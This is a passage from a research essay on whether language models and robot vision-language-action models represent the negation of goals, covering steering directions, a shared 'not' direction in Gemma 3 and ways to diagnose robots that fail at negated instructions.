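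Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed robots' behaviour through internal directions for properties such as speed and direction of movement. These properties concern how a robot moves, and they have no obvious negation in the sense that a goal set does. None of these experiments showed that applying an operation to the representation of one goal made the agent pursue that goal's negation.

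### A shared "not" in language models

The closest evidence for a general *not* comes from language models that answer questions. Yoon and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B's activity for questions with and without a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" At the last word of the prompt, the negation shifted the activity in a similar direction for questions about very different subjects. The individual shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with the mean shift, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Subtracting this direction from the activity for a negated question restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

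This is a shared effect of "not" that helps control the output, but it isn't enough for an algebra, even setting aside the cases where removing it did not restore the answer. Double negation rules out operations like this one, which shift in a single direction. The shift also suppresses "Madrid", whereas people seem to retrieve the original meaning first and use it to work out what to exclude. In an algebra, N must act on a representation of the original goal. A model that suppresses "Madrid" can answer correctly without representing "any city except Madrid".

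Zhou and colleagues found representations of negated phrases, such as "not gas", in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. These come closer to an algebra because later operations could use them. But the prompts negated single concepts, so the results don't show whether the same process could negate a phrase that already contains *and* or *not*. The prompts also tested answers rather than goals, and a model that can complete a sentence about solids and gases may be unable to use the same representation to guide a robot.

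Two agents can behave alike even if only one has an orderly representation of its tasks. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, one network receives an unrelated code for each task. Another receives codes built from ten shared vectors, for features such as responding in the same direction as a stimulus or in the opposite one. Both networks could in principle perform every practised task perfectly. But only the second network's codes allow the same change to turn "same direction" into "opposite direction" in every task. The researchers built this structure into the input, so finding it there would not show what the network had learned.

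### When an agent fails at "not"

Failure is also inconclusive, because it may come from interpreting the sentence. CERLLA, for example, did worse with GPT-3.5 as its translator than with GPT-4, although the value functions and the exact operations on them were the same. From behaviour alone, someone might have concluded that the weaker version couldn't combine goals.

The robots that failed at "not" also had separate goals to choose from. NegaAlign corrected most of π0.5's failures without changing any of the original model's parameters, including those that generate movements, so the model must already have had the skills and the ability to select them. It may have lacked an operation for turning "steel bowl" into "any other bowl", or it may have had one that the sentence did not trigger.

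An agent can also fail after interpreting the instruction correctly, as suggested by OpenVLA's targets, which are readable but mostly unused. To locate the fault, researchers could bypass the sentence and write the representation of a permitted goal directly into the network. If the robot then fetched the right object, it would have a usable representation of that goal, and the fault would lie in how it dealt with "not". If it still failed, the goal might not be separable from the network's other representations, or the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the network.
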